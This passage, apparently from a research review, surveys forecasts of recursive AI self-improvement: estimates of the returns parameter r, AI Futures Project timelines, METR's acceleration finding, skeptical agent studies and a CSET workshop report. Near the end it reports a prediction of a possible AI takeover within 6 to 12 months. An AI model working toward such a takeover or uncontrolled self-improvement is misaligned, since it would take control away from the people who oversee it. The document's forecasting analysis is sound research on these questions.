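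Progress can't accelerate forever, because r has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of fast progress either. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial speed-up from full automation as a separate parameter. Suppose automation makes software progress ten times as fast at first, and r is 0.7. The company then gets between seven and eight doublings in the first year, compared with fewer than three at today's pace. After that, progress becomes slower than it is now.

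The initial speed-up could be large because a company could run millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In METR's RE-Bench, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI system would cost no more to run than today's models.

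### Estimates of r

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that feedback from automated research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so that progress accelerates. According to Epoch AI, estimates of r in the literature are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that both it and Eth and Davidson's paper draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

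Ho and Whitfill's later estimates cover three subfields of AI research. Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third range lies entirely above 1, the value below which the self-improvement loop would slow down.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

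The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers produces about 2.6 times as much progress, which is surprising because larger groups usually duplicate some work. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take 23 months if λ were 1 and 32 months if it were 0.7.

The data behind these numbers are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out researchers in neighboring fields whose work also helped. Researchers have estimated r from training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how efficiently finished models run. Most estimates of r also leave out progress in post-training and scaffolding, which could make them too low. Economists have tested this kind of model on growth of a few percent a year, but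 forecasters now apply it to much faster growth.

Even the speed of past software progress is uncertain. Epoch AI found that published estimates for pre-training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because companies rarely disclose training compute and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Some trend lines use data from only a handful of models.

Companies also added chips while they were hiring, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers contributed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calculates that allowing for the role of compute cuts the returns to research labor to about a third, which puts them below 1. The next table extends that calculation, using Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI's staff and compute and varying the two least certain inputs. An r above 1 means the loop accelerates with a fixed number of chips.

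| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if compute doesn't matter | r with a labor exponent of 0.55 | r with a labor exponent of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The rows span Ho's 80% range for the yearly gain. One company's records are therefore compatible with anything from a loop that dies out quickly to one that explodes. If some past gains came from using known methods in ever larger training runs, those gains would not continue with a fixed number of chips, and every value in the table would be too high.

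Training runs could slow the loop even if r is above 1, because they can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling of software takes only 2.6 months, so a company would by then find better methods faster than it could train models with them. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting shorter. Companies can also improve an existing model through further post-training.

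### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed timelines, which have moved a lot in both directions. In December 2025, the group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

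The group also compares events with its *AI 2027* scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. By November the group judged that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a simple method for estimating the date of the coding milestone. It assumes that coding uplift minus 1, the part of the speedup that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made coding 2 times as fast, that the added part doubled every five months, and that the milestone required an uplift of 20. The added part would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone at about May 2028.

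The date depends heavily on the current uplift. If coding was already 4 times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the milestone would arrive around September 2027. At 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it would arrive in the spring of 2030. Kokotajlo estimated the growth rate partly from the same staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo used a longer one because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and because colleagues expected slower growth.

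The full model can also estimate the milestone from company revenue or METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But each method needs a guess about the level that corresponds to full automation of coding, and Kokotajlo made all three guesses, so the agreement is better evidence that the guesses were consistent than that they were right.

In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which changed the forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Assuming nobody deliberately slows down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given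 such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Method | Main input | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | The recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend labor uplift exponentially | Staff self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of work at each automation level | Anthropic's internal ratings | Late 2027 |
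| Extend the rise in uplift per point of measured capability | Staff self-reports, or an assumption that AI caused no speed-up before the past year | December or July 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's result | METR's estimate of AI's contribution | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but the methods share inputs. Two of them use staff self-reports, and METR's estimate affects most of the others. If METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI, several of the dates would move later.

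The last method, which keeps only the runs that match, assumes that the model was sound and its settings were wrong. But in August, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November at less than 4%. An outcome that unlikely could also mean that the model leaves out something important, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish which explanation was right. Adding one more estimate, that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May, makes the forecast later.

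### Extrapolations from speed and task length

Cotra extrapolates from the same METR assessment to an even earlier result, superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this extrapolation naive. In a simple version, suppose Anthropic progressed at twice its old pace throughout the year to October 2026, and that its pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The next two years' worth would take six months, the following two would take three months, and ten years' worth would take less than 12 months. If the pace stayed at twice the old one, ten years' worth would take five years.

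METR measured the first doubling. The later doublings, which nobody has yet observed, account for nearly all of the difference between 12 months and five years. If the number of chips is fixed, these later doublings would continue only if r is above 1. They could continue at a lower r if the number of chips grew each year, but the chip supply would then limit them.

Chan and colleagues forecast from the length of tasks instead. They extend METR's time horizons at the pace since 2024, doubling about every three months, and conclude that AI will complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. A three-month project of 500 hours is 3.6 doublings from November's horizon of about a work week. AI would reach that length in autumn 2027 at the recent pace, or around the end of 2028 if horizons went back to doubling every seven months.

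These dates are for well-specified tasks and a 50% success rate. If AI's performance on companies' own research tasks is five doublings behind, as Naam's comparison suggested, the projected date would be early 2029 even at the recent pace. The extrapolation also covers only automation. A model's ability to finish a three-month project would not by itself show that progress would accelerate afterward. Chan and colleagues use their estimates of r to address that question.

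### The skeptical case

Some skeptics doubt that AI is close to taking over whole research projects. Many forecasts assume that researchers will hand entire projects to agents and get back results they can use. Kirgis and colleagues tested this assumption on two unpublished papers, and their agents failed to satisfy the original researchers. Reviewers gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

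How the agents failed matters for modeling recursive self-improvement. They spent less than half of their budget for AI use and finished with hours to spare, although the papers had not met their own standard. AI reviewers never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds of review. They raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with another model and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

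More time or computing power probably would not have made these projects succeed, since the agents left both unused. This casts doubt on the assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort, because millions of copies that all stop at the same point may add little. Chan and colleagues raise the related possibility that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If quality matters that much, each improvement in AI's ability would raise research effort by more than their model assumes.

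The study supports a later date for full automation, but it contains no trend from which to calculate that date. Its agents ran on models that their developers have since replaced, and two papers can't show how fast the failures are disappearing.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts more of the case for rapid progress. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he wrote that AI coding assistants were setting up a year or more of rapid progress, and that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff. His claim about takeoff concerns how the self-improvement loop behaves, so failures on individual projects can neither support nor refute it.

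### What each instrument contributes

Forecasting a timeline requires a present level of automation, a rate of improvement, an exponent for labor and a value of r. Each instrument helps estimate some of these.

| Instrument | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time-use data | The hours AI could save, and so the ceiling if the mix of work stays the same | The value of the remaining tasks; r |
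| Task lists | How much of the work AI does, and which tasks remain | Labor uplift; whether the last tasks are much harder |
| Tests on research tasks | What AI can do alone, and how quickly that is growing | Performance on open-ended projects; the labor exponent; r |
| Staff self-reports | Labor uplift and its growth, with large errors | The labor exponent; r |
| Company records | Labor uplift from code; growth in staff and chips, which estimates of r require | How much each input contributed |
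| Direct measurement of progress | The overall progress speed-up | How much AI caused; whether it would continue with fixed compute |
| Expert surveys | Informed guesses about dates and obstacles | Independent evidence for any of the parameters |

None of the instruments measures r under full automation, because no company has fully automated its research. Estimates based on historical data describe human researchers who had more chips every year. A forecaster who uses them has to assume that the same returns would apply to millions of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips.

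The instruments therefore provide more evidence about when AI might take over research than about what would happen next. Even a perfect measurement of today's labor uplift would be compatible with an r of either 0.7 or 1.2.

### Can new data decide the dispute?

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automating AI research with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., January 2026), the workshop report, concludes that new data on automation might not settle whether progress will accelerate or plateau, because people on each side have assumptions that let them explain contrary evidence.

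The participants had four patterns in mind. In an explosion, AI's boost to research grows from 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but the extra effort produces too few improvements to keep the self-improvement loop going. In the third pattern, some tasks are hard to automate and limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. In the last, which Toner and colleagues call an expanding pie, research keeps requiring new kinds of human work, so people stay central even if progress is very fast.

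Early evidence looks much the same in all four cases. Someone who expects acceleration can see a weakness, such as trouble using a mouse and keyboard, as a tool problem that better software will soon fix. Rapid automation may not persuade someone who expects a plateau, because they can see it as progress on the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, which means AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

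Evidence from the rest of 2026 largely supported this. METR's doubling is consistent with an explosion, but also with the year of rapid progress that Lambert had expected without a takeoff. Agents can do the engineering but can't choose a good research question, which fits Amdahl's law. The monitoring work that Anthropic's staff have taken on fits the expanding pie. Nobody can test for a fizzle until AI does most of the research.

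*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected responses to METR's assessment. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, while many skeptics remained unconvinced. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) stressed that Anthropic had removed the most useful evidence and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

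The data did change some minds, however. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) explains the change by going through the three stages of the loop. Better AI turned out to add much more research labor than Davidson had thought. More labor raised total research effort slightly more than expected, since progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute. A given amount of effort also seemed to produce somewhat more progress than expected.

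Davidson concluded that full automation was closer and an intelligence explosion more likely, but that it "could still go either way." The result counts against the extreme view that extra labor hardly helps without more compute. It doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson's argument is also weaker if hiring or experiment compute sped up as well, and Tadepalli argued that experiment compute probably did.

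CSET's finding therefore holds better for the shape of the curve than for its timing, and better for vague views than for precise ones. The AI Futures Project had published a probability, so everyone could see that the result was unlikely under its model. A skeptic who predicts an eventual plateau without saying where has made no prediction that can be checked this way.

Skeptics could use Amdahl's law to state a ceiling on labor uplift. If they set it at 2, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 would already contradict it. Cotra's estimate of 10 would mean that tasks AI can't speed up take at most a tenth of researchers' time, if the mix of work stays the same. Once skeptics had stated a ceiling, the disagreement would be about whose estimate of uplift is right, which companies could investigate now.

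Waiting for clearer evidence is risky. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and generating ideas, up to setting a research strategy. They warn that AI may show little progress on the highest-ranked tasks until shortly before full automation. In 2026, agents could do the engineering and run experiments, but they were still poor at judging what the results meant and what to try next. This pattern is consistent with either a lasting plateau or the last stage before full automation.
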